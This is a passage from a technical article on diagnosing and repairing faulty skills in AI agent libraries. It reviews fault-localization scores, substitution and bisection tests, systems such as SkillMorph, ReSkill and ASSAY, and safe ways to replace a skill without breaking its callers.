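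A better clue in the same log is that get_record is the only one of the three skills that appears in all 92 failures. *Doric* describes a class of scores for programs with only one fault. Every failing run must execute that fault, so these scores rank the parts that all failing runs share above the rest. Here they would rank get_record first. With two separate faults, though, neither has to appear in every failure, and a sound skill like log_in could rank first.

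Masked faults do more damage because they cause failed runs to be logged as successes. Suppose runs 2 and 6 were logged this way because nobody noticed gaps in the tables they delivered. Composite A would then score 1.00, get_price 0.58 and get_record only 0.50.

### Breaking ties by changing something

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) reviewed 90 studies in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* and concluded that even detailed logs may not provide enough evidence. A tie between get_record and summarise_record is an example. To break it, the owner has to change something and see whether the result changes.

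The change that takes the least work is to run each skill alone, as an agent should after two or three failed rewrites. To tell which of these two skills is at fault, the owner also has to give summarise_record a complete record, so that a gap left by get_record can't affect the summary. For code skills this takes only a few calls, but it won't find a mismatch between two skills that each work alone, such as the mix of euros and dollars in the earlier example.

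Another option is to swap in a substitute for the skill and rerun the task with everything else the same. The substitute could be a corrected version of the skill, a different skill for the same job, or a saved output known to be right. Dong and colleagues did this in their study of harmful skills. They searched two public sites for substitutes and kept up to five skills whose names and descriptions resembled the original's.

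Dong and colleagues confirmed 125 failures, 87 by comparing one skill with another and 38 by comparing a skill with no skill. Substituting another skill was useful because a task that an agent can't solve without any skill provides no successful run to compare with. But only 87 of the 245 candidates from substitution survived review, compared with 38 of 70 from the runs without skills. Part of this difference comes from the counting, since they listed failures found by both comparisons only under the comparison with no skill.

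A success after a swap can be luck, particularly with instruction skills. If a task succeeds half the time regardless of the skill, one success is weak evidence that the swap helped, but five in a row would happen by chance only about 3% of the time.

Some systems replay part of a run instead of starting again. *DoVer* (2025) describes one for teams of agents. A model proposes which step caused the failure, then the system edits that step, replays the run from there, and checks whether the new run succeeds or at least gets further than the original. *CausalFlow* (2026) uses a similar method on single steps and reports that it turned a substantial fraction of failed runs into successes. A successful replay can confirm that the edited step mattered, but it doesn't prove that the step was the original fault, because the edit may have made up for an earlier mistake.

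A successful run on the same input can help identify a fault even if nobody changes anything. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) planted ten types of fault in five agent systems and recorded matching runs without the fault. Models were poor at naming the fault and its location from the logs, but they did better on some types of fault when they also had the matching run.

### Halving the list of suspects

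Swapping one skill at a time is slow if a failed task used many skills. Suppose it used 16 code skills and one is at fault. The owner can find it in four reruns on the same inputs:

1. Supply correct outputs for eight of the skills and rerun the task.
2. If the run now succeeds, the fault is among those eight. If it still fails, the fault is among the other eight.
3. Return all the skills to normal, then repeat the test with half of the remaining suspects until one is left.

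This search needs correct outputs for each skill and a failure that recurs on the same inputs, as get_record's does. It also assumes a single fault. If each half contains a fault, correcting either half alone leaves the run failing, and the search can end on a sound skill. Rerunning with only the final suspect corrected would reveal the mistake, because the run would still fail.

*Switching skills on and off at random* suits instruction skills better, because it averages over many runs. *Not All Skills Help* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system named ASSAY that does this. It draws 12 random subsets of the library, with each skill having a 40% chance of being in each subset, and runs 15 test tasks with each subset, for 180 runs in total. A skill's effect on a task is the success rate with the skill minus the success rate without it. Because each skill is included independently,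 two skills that an agent would normally see together no longer get the same score.

The estimates for single tasks are rough because each skill is in only about five of the 12 subsets. The standard error of a skill's effect on one task can be as large as 0.29. According to *Artifact-to-Capability* (2026), ASSAY found with GPT-5.1 that the effects of more than 90% of 103 skills varied by more than 0.40 between tasks. With 15 estimates per skill, chance alone could produce a spread that wide. The 90% figure is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the same skill helps on some tasks and hurts on others.

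ASSAY reduces the noise by averaging over the eight test tasks most similar to the new one, then hides the skills it predicts will hurt. This seems to help. On the harder of two test sets of everyday app tasks, GPT-5.1 completed 66.4% of tasks with ASSAY and 52.5% without a skill library. ASSAY also adds a few handwritten skills and reorganises the library, but the researchers attribute most of the gain to hiding skills.

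Random removal doesn't work directly on a library with nested code skills. Hiding get_record would break summarise_record and build_report, and both would look worse for a reason unrelated to their own code. The owner would have to replace get_record with a correct version instead of hiding it.

### Applying the method to instructions

A log can show that a program called get_record, but not which sentences of an instruction skill the model followed. Tian and colleagues warn the judges in their system that an applied skill "is not proof that the agent followed it".

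One approach is to have the agent report which parts of a skill it used during each test, as in the system that *Synapse* (2026) describes. The system flags the parts used in failed tests. Some of these parts had nothing to do with the failure, so the system scores the evidence against each one and keeps only those that score above a threshold. The agent's reports may not be reliable. *Artifact-to-Capability* cites an experiment on single questions in which the consistency of models' own accounts of a skill's influence never exceeded 0.43 on mathematical tasks.

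Another method is to score the agent's actions, which do appear in the log. *Who is Introducing the Failure?* (Ge, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system named FAMAS that does this for teams of agents. When a task fails, FAMAS runs it 20 more times. A language model then converts each log into a list of agents, actions and results, and groups entries that mean the same thing, because two runs rarely describe an action in the same words. FAMAS scores each entry with a formula similar to Ochiai, adjusted for actions that an agent repeats often.

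In one failed run, an agent had to find a number in a university paper about whether a dragon could live on fish. It searched the web with a poor description and later repeated the mistake. A language model that read the log blamed a different step, where the words "Error" and "file not found" appeared. Repeating the task showed that failed runs often contained the poor search, while successful runs typically used a better one.

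FAMAS named the correct step in 29.35% of the 184 failures in Who&When, the benchmark on which Zhang and colleagues' methods reached about 14%. Most of the failures therefore remained unexplained. The formula mattered a great deal:

| Method | Correct step |
|---|---|
| FAMAS | 29.4% |
| FAMAS with plain Ochiai | 21.7% |
| random choice | 14.4% |
| FAMAS with Tarantula | 2.2% |

A likely reason for Tarantula's result is that it gives the top score to every action that appears only in failed runs, and Ge and colleagues count a tie for first place as a wrong answer. FAMAS is also slow. It takes an average of 105 minutes per failure, mostly to repeat the task and process the logs.

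### SkillMorph

The same group extended this idea from runs to skills. Ge, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Guided Fault Localization for Agent Skill Evolution*, describe SkillMorph, which looks for suspicious actions first and then for the skill text that led to them. Each round has five steps:

1. The agent attempts every practice task three times with the current skills.
2. A language model rewrites each run as a sequence of actions, with the situation before and after each one.
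3. SkillMorph counts how many failed and successful runs contain each action, adds up the counts across tasks, and ranks the actions with the Ochiai formula.
4. For each of the top ten actions, a model looks at which skills and files the agent had read, then narrows the search to particular lines.
5. A model proposes revisions, selects the ones with good evidence, and combines them into a single edit of the library.

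Unlike the usual count, SkillMorph treats a successful run as evidence against an action if that action caused an error the agent later repaired. This could expose some faults that the final result hides, but only if the error is visible in the log, and an empty field from get_record might not be.

The other change takes the previous round into account. If an action appeared in three failed runs before the last revision and in one after it, SkillMorph multiplies the new count of 1 by 0.67. If the count rose from one to three, it multiplies the 3 by 1.33, which gives about 4. This shifts attention from problems that are already improving to problems that a revision made worse.

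Ge and colleagues illustrate the whole process with a skill for building servers that let agents use an application's functions. In one practice task, the agent loaded documents through one connection to a temporary database and searched through another, which couldn't access them. In another, the server kept running after its user had disconnected. Both mistakes came after the agent read the same reference file, which lacked rules for either case. The main instructions also lacked a backup method for testing the server. SkillMorph edited two sections of the reference file and one section of the main instructions together. A third task, which SkillMorph hadn't been given, failed in both ways with the old skill and succeeded with the new one.

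Ge and colleagues tested SkillMorph on two benchmarks, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash in the Claude Code agent program. SWE-Skills-Bench has 49 separate software engineering skills with ten tasks each. SkillMorph revised each skill using five of its tasks and tested it on the other five, then did the same with the two halves switched. CannBot is a set of 12 skills that work together to write low-level programs for Ascend AI chips, with 15 tasks for practice and 15 for testing. The agent attempted each test task three times:

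| Benchmark | Measure | Original skills | After SkillMorph | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Skills-Bench | tasks solved at least once | 82.5% | 95.5% | 16% |
| SWE-Skills-Bench | successful runs | 75.4% | 92.2% | 22% |
| SWE-Skills-Bench | tasks solved all three times | 68.0% | 88.4% | 30% |
| CannBot | tasks solved at least once | 80.0% | 93.3% | 17% |
| CannBot | successful runs | 66.7% | 93.3% | 40% |
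| CannBot | tasks solved all three times | 46.7% | 93.3% | 100% |

The 100% gain on CannBot is an increase from seven tasks to 14. Compared with CAP-Evolve, the strongest of four other systems that revise skills, SkillMorph solved 17 more of the 490 SWE-Skills-Bench tasks all three times, and three more of the 15 CannBot tasks. On SWE-Skills-Bench, nine tasks succeeded less often with SkillMorph's revised skills than with the original ones, compared with 36 for CAP-Evolve.

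The researchers also removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. These are the shares of tasks that the agent solved all three times:

| Version | SWE-Skills-Bench | CannBot |
|---|---|---|
| complete SkillMorph | 88.4% | 93.3% |
| without comparing rounds | 85.3% | 80.0% |
| one run per practice task | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| without tracing actions to skill text | 82.2% | 60.0% |

Tracing suspicious actions to particular lines and repeating each task therefore both seem worthwhile. The CannBot differences amount to between two and five tasks, so they are less certain. Ge and colleagues measured task success, not how often the edited text was at fault, so some edits could have added useful advice without correcting the mistake that caused a failure. A round of practice runs took about 49 minutes for one SWE-Skills-Bench skill and about two hours for CannBot.

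SkillMorph can edit several skills at once, which helps when the fault is in how they work together. But the skills in these benchmarks are mainly instructions, and neither test included a planted fault in a skill that others call. The results are good evidence that comparing runs before editing instructions helps, but weaker evidence that the method would identify get_record as the faulty skill.

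### Waiting for the same cause to recur

A high Ochiai score shows that a skill is often present when tasks fail, as log_in was, but not that it failed for the same reason each time. *ReSkill* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds this condition for a coding agent that writes and improves programs for robots that handle objects. If the same skill fails for the same reason across tasks, or across different arrangements of the objects, the agent revises that skill and leaves the plans that call it unchanged.

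For example, tall objects swung in the robot's gripper and landed off target, so the agent wrote a general rule to grasp them above their centre of mass. *SkillBoost* (2026) describes a similar approach for instruction skills that groups failures sharing a defect so that one edit can fix them all.

In the invented library, suppose build_report crashes on an empty address and a separate customer lookup task crashes on an empty phone number. If the log shows that get_record returned both empty values, the rule identifies get_record as the suspect. If a lost connection caused the second crash, the two failures have different causes and the rule doesn't apply. New code that appears in only one task can't meet the rule's cross-task condition, so this rule, like Ochiai, shifts suspicion away from the newest skill as evidence accumulates.

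The rule depends on a log in which each step of a ReSkill program records a pass, a failure or an uncertain result, along with the cause and the evidence. The steps' own checks can miss the fault. In a task where the robot puts tools in their slots, 26 of 202 late attempts failed, and in 24 of those every step had passed its check. The agent found from video that some tools weren't lying flat, so it added a check for tilt and a way to press the tools down.

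Sun and colleagues also found that a sensible repair to one skill can lower success on the whole task. Two revisions meant to improve how the robot set down a pair of pliers lowered success on the tool task from 33 of 40 attempts to 26 and 27. ReSkill rejected both and went back to the earlier version. Later revisions to that version raised success to 38 of 40.

Across ten simulated tasks, average success rose from 30.0% for the first programs to 86.2% for the final ones on arrangements the agent had used during development. The final programs averaged 83.6% on other arrangements, although the system used some of those to choose which versions to keep. Sun and colleagues didn't test ReSkill without its rule about recurring causes, so the rule's share of the gain is unknown. Even with the rule, many repairs didn't help. Of the 119 revisions that changed only skills and had enough matching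 runs to compare, 58 raised the success rate.

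## Replacing a faulty skill without breaking the skills built on it

Suppose the evidence from many runs points to get_record, and a comparison with the database confirms the fault. The owner now has to change a skill that summarise_record and build_report depend on. A safe order of work is:

1. *Suspend the skill.* Stop the agent from using get_record in new tasks, and have its callers either stop or use a slower substitute, such as a direct database query.
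2. *List its dependents.* The call graph gives summarise_record and build_report.
3. *Repair it.* Save the repair as a new version and keep the old one.
4. *Test it alone.* Run the new version on the records that exposed the fault, then on records that the old version handled correctly.
5. *Re-test the dependents from the lowest level up.* Test summarise_record, then build_report.
6. *Search for copies of the old code.* Other skills may contain the same faulty lines.

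The owner can then lift the suspension and redo any saved reports that contain gaps.

Suspending a skill is safer than deleting it, because deleting get_record would make every report crash. Li gives the example of a maintenance cycle that quarantines a skill of little use instead of deleting it and checks each edit before adding it to the library.

Someone still has to write the repair, because the automatic repair in SkillOps only restores missing files from another skill with identical text, according to Song and colleagues, and get_record has no missing files. Language models can attempt more, but in SkillFlow fewer models could repair a bad skill than write a new one. A repair therefore needs as much testing as a new skill. Testing one affected record is enough to show whether this fault is gone, because it recurs on every call for that record. But it would again take 74 tests to have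 a 95% chance of finding a new fault that affects 4% of records.

The order of re-testing matters because a failure in build_report could come from its own code or from summarise_record. If the owner tests each skill only after everything it calls has passed, a failure has fewer possible causes. Testing build_report first could also waste work, since any later change to summarise_record would mean testing build_report again.

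Exact copies are easy to find by comparing hashes, as SkillOps does. A hash is a short code computed from a skill's text, so identical texts have the same hash. A copy with renamed variables has a different hash but still behaves like the original. To find such copies, the owner can run every skill that reads the database on one of the affected records and look for the same empty field.

### Why a correct repair can break a caller

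The agent wrote summarise_record while get_record was returning empty fields, so summarise_record may contain a line that replaces an empty field with "unknown". Suppose the repaired get_record returns every value the database holds, and raises an error if there is no value. This is an improvement, because an empty field used to mean either that the database had no value or that get_record had failed to return it. But summarise_record has no code to handle the error. If the database has no value for 2% of records, about 33% of reports on 20 records will now crash (1 − 0.98²⁰).

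The owner can avoid this by making the two changes separately. The repaired skill would return the right value if there is one and an empty field otherwise, as summarise_record expects. A later edit to both skills together would replace the empty field with an error.

Repairing a skill can silently break a caller that already corrects for the fault. Suppose get_record had returned amounts in cents instead of the euros stated in its description, and the agent had made summarise_record divide by 100. After the repair, summarise_record would still divide, so a price of 25 euros would appear as 0.25. Nothing would crash, and get_record would pass all its own tests.

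| What the caller does about the fault | What happens after a correct repair |
|---|---|
| nothing | its results improve |
| replaces an empty field with "unknown" | its results improve, unless the new version raises an error instead |
| fetches the missing value itself | its results stay the same, and the extra code is unnecessary |
| corrects the wrong value | it changes a value that is already right |

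Tests can depend on a fault too. If someone created the expected summaries by running the old skills, the tests will fail when the gaps disappear. The owner should compare a failed result with the database before deciding that the repair is wrong.

### Pinning callers or moving them all at once

When the new version is ready, the owner can move every caller to it at once, or pin callers to the old version and move them one at a time. Software developers face the same choice whenever a package they use has a new release. *Byam* (2025) presents a system that uses language models to fix projects after breaking dependency updates, which it defines as updates that make a project's build fail. It notes that these updates often discourage developers from upgrading.

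Package developers usually announce incompatible changes with a new major version number, while minor and patch releases are supposed to be safe. Estimates of how often those releases break other packages vary, but *I depended on you and you broke me* (2023), a study of npm, found that about 12% of packages that used others ran into a breaking change from a non-major release. Minor and patch releases introduced 44% of all the breaking changes it found, so an update labeled as compatible still needs to be tested.

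*An Overview and Catalogue of Dependency Challenges in Open Source Software* (2024) cites a study of 30,548 Java dependencies in which only 2.3% of upgrades made the client project's tests fail. *Breaking-Good* (2024) cites a study of 18,415 Java packages in which 11.6% of updates introduced changes that broke clients. The 2.3% figure is probably too low because it includes only problems that tests detected, and Hejderup and Gousios found that tests in Java projects missed more than half of planted faults.

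At these rates, an update to a primitive with 30 callers would break between 0.7 and 3.5 of them on average. A small repair should break fewer, since package updates also include redesigns and new features. But if the same agent wrote the callers, they may all have adapted to the fault in the same way, so they could break together.

Breakage also travels through intermediate packages. Indirect dependencies caused 38 of the 243 breaking updates examined in *Breaking-Good*. *BUMP* (2024), a benchmark of breaking updates, cites a study in which they caused most of the compilation errors in client projects. One update can cause many errors, which may explain the difference. The owner should re-test indirect dependents as well as direct callers.

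| | Move every caller at once | Pin callers and move them one at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong results from the old fault | stop at once | continue until each caller moves |
| Callers that adapted to the fault | may all break together | keep working until someone tests them |
| Versions to maintain | one | two or more |

*Harnessing LLM Agents with Skill Programs* (2026) describes a library that always switches all callers to a skill's new version at once, because the agent loads only the latest version. The system saves each accepted revision under a new version number and keeps the old version on disk so that people can replay earlier runs.

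Pinning is harder when skills are nested. build_report doesn't call get_record directly, so pinning it to the old get_record has no effect. The owner would have to pin build_report to a version of summarise_record that uses the old get_record. Mixed versions can also conflict. A report that used both the old and new get_record could show some amounts in cents and others in euros.

Old versions can also stop working when something outside the library changes. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (Fan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes SkillGuard, which looks for outdated assumptions about packages, services and settings in a skill's instructions. It treats a version number as a condition to check if the skill requires it, and as harmless if it's only in a comment. In a test on known changes with its strongest model, SkillGuard found 76% of the problems and raised no false alarms. It doesn't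 check pins between skills, but an owner could list those as conditions too and check that each old version still works.

For a fault like the one in get_record, pins are most useful as a temporary measure. The owner can pin the dependents to the old version, test them against the new one, move each dependent that passes, and then retire the old version. If the wrong results could do harm in the meantime, the owner should also suspend the dependents.

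### Using a test of one skill to decide what to re-test

Re-testing every skill that depends on the replaced one is practical for a few code skills, but it takes much longer when each test is a full run of a robot or an agent. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) studied whether testing the new skill on its own could replace some of those runs, in *Regression Test Selection for Updated Capability Modules in Compositional ML Systems*.

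Their simulated robot divides each task into four phases: reach, grasp, lift and place. A separate neural network controls each phase, so a task uses a chain of four. The researchers trained four versions of each network, differing only in random seed. In the main task, two arms fit a peg into a hole. To simulate an update, they replaced one network in a chain, kept the other three, and ran the old and new chains from the same 100 starting positions.

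They also measured how often each network succeeded when it controlled the robot for a whole run. This required only 16 scores, one per network, although the networks can form 256 chains. One reaching network scored 88%, and none of the others scored above 32%. Adding the strong network to a chain that lacked it raised the chain's success rate by 46 to 55 percentage points, and removing it from its own chain lowered the rate by 31 to 59 points.

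Qin and colleagues turned this into a rule, the Hybrid Selector:

1. Compare the old and new networks' scores from the solo tests.
2. If the scores differ by at least 10 points, keep the better network without testing the chain.
3. Otherwise, run the new chain, and accept the update if its success rate is no more than 5 points below the old chain's.

They tried the rule on 48 possible updates. They counted an update as good only if the new chain succeeded more often than the old one, so a tie was bad. Of the 48 updates, 24 were good.

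| Method | Right decisions | Bad updates accepted | Updates that needed a chain test |
|---|---|---|---|
| solo scores only | 36 of 48 | 11 of 24 | none |
| Hybrid Selector | 39 of 48 | 9 of 24 | 24 of 48 |
| testing every chain | 36 of 48 | 12 of 24 | all |

Testing every chain wasn't the most accurate method because the chain test allows a drop of up to 5 points, while the standard for a good update allows none. All 12 mistakes made by testing every chain were small drops or ties. With 30 runs per chain instead of 100, testing every chain was right 85.4% of the time and the Hybrid Selector 75.0%.

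The Hybrid Selector's lead of three decisions could also be luck. When the researchers made decisions with half of the runs and judged them with the other half, the rule was right 68.8% or 77.1% of the time, depending on which half they used to decide. In one of those cases, the solo scores alone did slightly better. The result is good evidence that the rule can halve the number of chain tests on this task without losing much accuracy, but it doesn't show that fewer tests are better.

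The method also has limits. On a door-opening task, a strong grasping network raised one chain's success rate from 0% to 83.3%, but a placing network that scored 80% alone left the same chain at 0% because the robot failed before reaching that phase. On four other tasks, none of the networks succeeded alone, so their individual scores couldn't be used to rank them. The figures for the Hybrid Selector come from one simulated task.

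In the invented library, repairing get_record raises its success rate from 96% to 100%, a gain of less than 10 points, so the rule would call for a test of build_report. But if the fault had affected 15% of records, the rule would accept the repair without that test, and the owner would miss the crash in summarise_record. A solo score doesn't measure how callers have adapted. For code skills, which usually run quickly, the owner should re-test every dependent and use solo scores only to decide which slow tests to run first.

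### A replacement that works alone but not with its partners

A replacement can fail even if it does the same job as the skill it replaces. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) describes experiments with *soft prompts*, short blocks of numbers placed before a language model's input. Researchers train the numbers until the model performs a task, without changing the model. Each skill was a block of 20 vectors that transformed a string of digits or edited a short record. For example, one skill turned 26647378 into 66473782 by moving the first digit to the end, and another then swapped the digits in each neighbouring pair to give 66747328.

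The models, which had between 0.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, averaged at most 7.6% accuracy when they had to apply two skills in one call. When they applied one skill, wrote down the result, and applied the other in a second call, they averaged between 88.2% and 100%.

The researchers then trained skills next to fixed partners. On two small models, the typical pair reached 98.0% and 95.3% accuracy in one call. When they replaced the partners with other soft prompts that had learned the same operations separately, the typical pair fell to 12.7% and 0.5%, even though every replacement was at least 90% accurate alone. The skills had learned to work with their particular partners, not with any soft prompt that performed the same operation.

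Repairing a pair of skills could also damage the skill that was edited. After the researchers edited one skill using eight examples of the combined task, its typical accuracy on its original task was between 0.9% and 23.0%, depending on the model and which skill they edited. When the training also included the original task, accuracy on that task stayed between 88.9% and 99.0%. That training used twice as many examples, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of practising the original task from the effect of having more examples. In one small model's library, a more heavily trained repair reached 90.4% with the partners used in training but only 10.4% with a partner left out of training, compared with 5.7% before any repair.

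These experiments don't show how often replacements fail in an agent's skill library. The tasks were synthetic, the models were small, and the researchers specified which skills the models should use and in what order. They also designed the replacement test after seeing earlier results, and ran it on only two models. They present their results as a reason to test text and code libraries, not as a prediction of what those tests would find.

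Code skills are probably less vulnerable, because get_record passes summarise_record an explicit value, much like the written result passed between two calls. Instruction skills that an agent loads into the same prompt are closer to the one-call case. When the researchers wrote some of the skills as documents with worked examples, 17 of 29 pairs on the largest model came within 10 points of the two-call result, but ten pairs still interfered, including all six in which the order of the edits mattered. An owner who replaces an instruction skill should therefore test it on its original task, with the skills the agent already loads alongside it, and with a few new ones.

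### What repairing a library can gain

In *Reconstruct, Practice, Go Real*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured the benefit of better skills separately from the effects of the rest of their system, RPG. RPG gives a language model a library of robot skills written as code. Other agents revise the library and the model's instructions after practice in simulation.

To isolate the effect of the skills, the researchers compared an earlier and a later version of the library on four tasks, with ten starting positions each. When a fixed script that could read exact positions from the simulator called the skills, success rose from 19 of 40 runs with the earlier library to 39 with the later one. When a language model chose the skills, success rose from 26 to 37.

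One fault resembled the one in get_record. The lifting skill requested a 6 cm movement, achieved 4.6 to 5.1 cm, and reported 6 cm to its caller. The researchers observed 13 lifts with the old version, and 12 failed. The new version measures how far the object moved and checks that the robot still holds it level. All 11 lifts observed with it succeeded. The later library also had new skills, including one for inserting pegs, so the gain of 20 runs doesn't come from the lifting repair alone.

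Some of the changes may have caused a small regression. In a separate set of 14 checks, both libraries passed 12, but the later one failed a sorting task that the earlier one had passed. Both libraries then passed that task in all five repeat trials, so the one failure could easily have been luck.

RPG tries to catch such regressions by running each proposed revision five times on each of its 22 practice tasks, or 110 runs per revision. A revision passes if the average success rate rises and no task loses more than one success. RPG then merges the chosen revisions and repeats the tests, because separate edits can conflict.

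Five runs per task can still miss harm. If a revision makes a task that always worked fail 20% of the time, there is a 74% chance that the task fails no more than one of its five runs. In separate tests after each of the 15 practice rounds, total success fell twice, by one run out of 220 each time. Over all the rounds, it rose from 28.6% to 95.0%, although the largest single gain came from new instructions for the model, with no change to the skills.

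### Later edits that erase useful skills

An edit can pass the current tests and still undo what earlier edits taught. *SKILL-KD* (Shi, Dou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a weaker model learns written skills from a stronger one. When the weaker model fails a task, the system compares both models' attempts, proposes an edit to the skills, and lets the weaker model try again. It keeps the edit only if the retry succeeds.

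When no record of past edits was kept, some of these repairs damaged older skills. In a set of spreadsheet tasks, one rule explained how to calculate a bonus across income tiers, including how to read currency amounts. A task about conditional sums later prompted an edit that shifted the rule towards general advice to write code that runs. The edit fixed a failure but weakened the instructions for calculating bonuses. Shi and colleagues call this *destructive-update drift*.

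In another case, the system kept changing a rule about whether to include units in an answer. Each edit suited the latest question. The first kept units such as "mg", the next dropped units that the question had already given, and the one after that changed the rule again for currencies.

Their remedy is an edit history. Each entry records the change, the reason for it, and a link to the runs that prompted it. Before editing a rule, the system can look up those runs and decide whether to change the rule, write a separate one, or do nothing. In the units example, this led it to write separate rules for units given in the question and for currency symbols in the document.

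The weaker model averaged 66.8 across five benchmarks with the history and 58.7 without it. Most of the gain came from spreadsheets (24.3 versus 14.6) and mathematics (54.8 versus 27.4), while the other three scores changed by less than 2 points. The examples of drift come from reading edit histories, so they don't show how often edits erase useful skills.

*When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a review of agents that write programs for robots and other equipment, describes a similar problem with shared code. A system named DynaHarness took a routine for reaching into a microwave and extended it to every kitchen fixture. The change passed its test, but in the next full evaluation, tasks that involved placing objects on a stove had 79 fewer successes. Undoing the change restored the lost successes. Testing only the microwave tasks would not have exposed this fault,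 so the re-test has to include tasks unrelated to the original failure.

The review also describes a stricter gate in a system named Recursia, which rejects a change if any one task loses more than one earlier success. The gate rejected a change that raised the total number of completed runs in its selection test from 7 to 11 out of 50, because one task lost two earlier successes. This limit protects existing skills but can also block useful repairs.

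Leaving old skills unchanged can also lower success rates. Li and colleagues report that RoboBridge, another robot system, had success rates of 83% and 94% on two sets of tasks when it could replace stored skills with versions that did better in tests. A variant that could add skills but not revise them reached 44% and 57%.

### How much of a library survives a changed primitive

An owner still can't estimate from these studies what share of a library will break after a repair. In their review, Li and colleagues found no robot study that measures this. To measure it, researchers would have to change a basic function, camera, robot or physical condition in a controlled way, then report what share of the stored code still works without adaptation.

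The closest results are for whole systems. In SEAR, a benchmark that reruns saved robot programs with hidden hardware faults, one program's success rate fell from 94.4% to 66.0%. This drop doesn't show how many skills in a library would fail, and a hardware fault is different from a repair to a skill.

An owner can make this measurement on a small scale whenever a primitive changes. Before editing any caller, the owner can run every dependent with both the old and new versions on saved inputs whose correct results are known, then count the dependents that worked before and now fail, and those that failed before and now work. If the repaired get_record raises an error for missing values, summarise_record and build_report would both appear in the first count, provided that the saved inputs include a record with a missing value.
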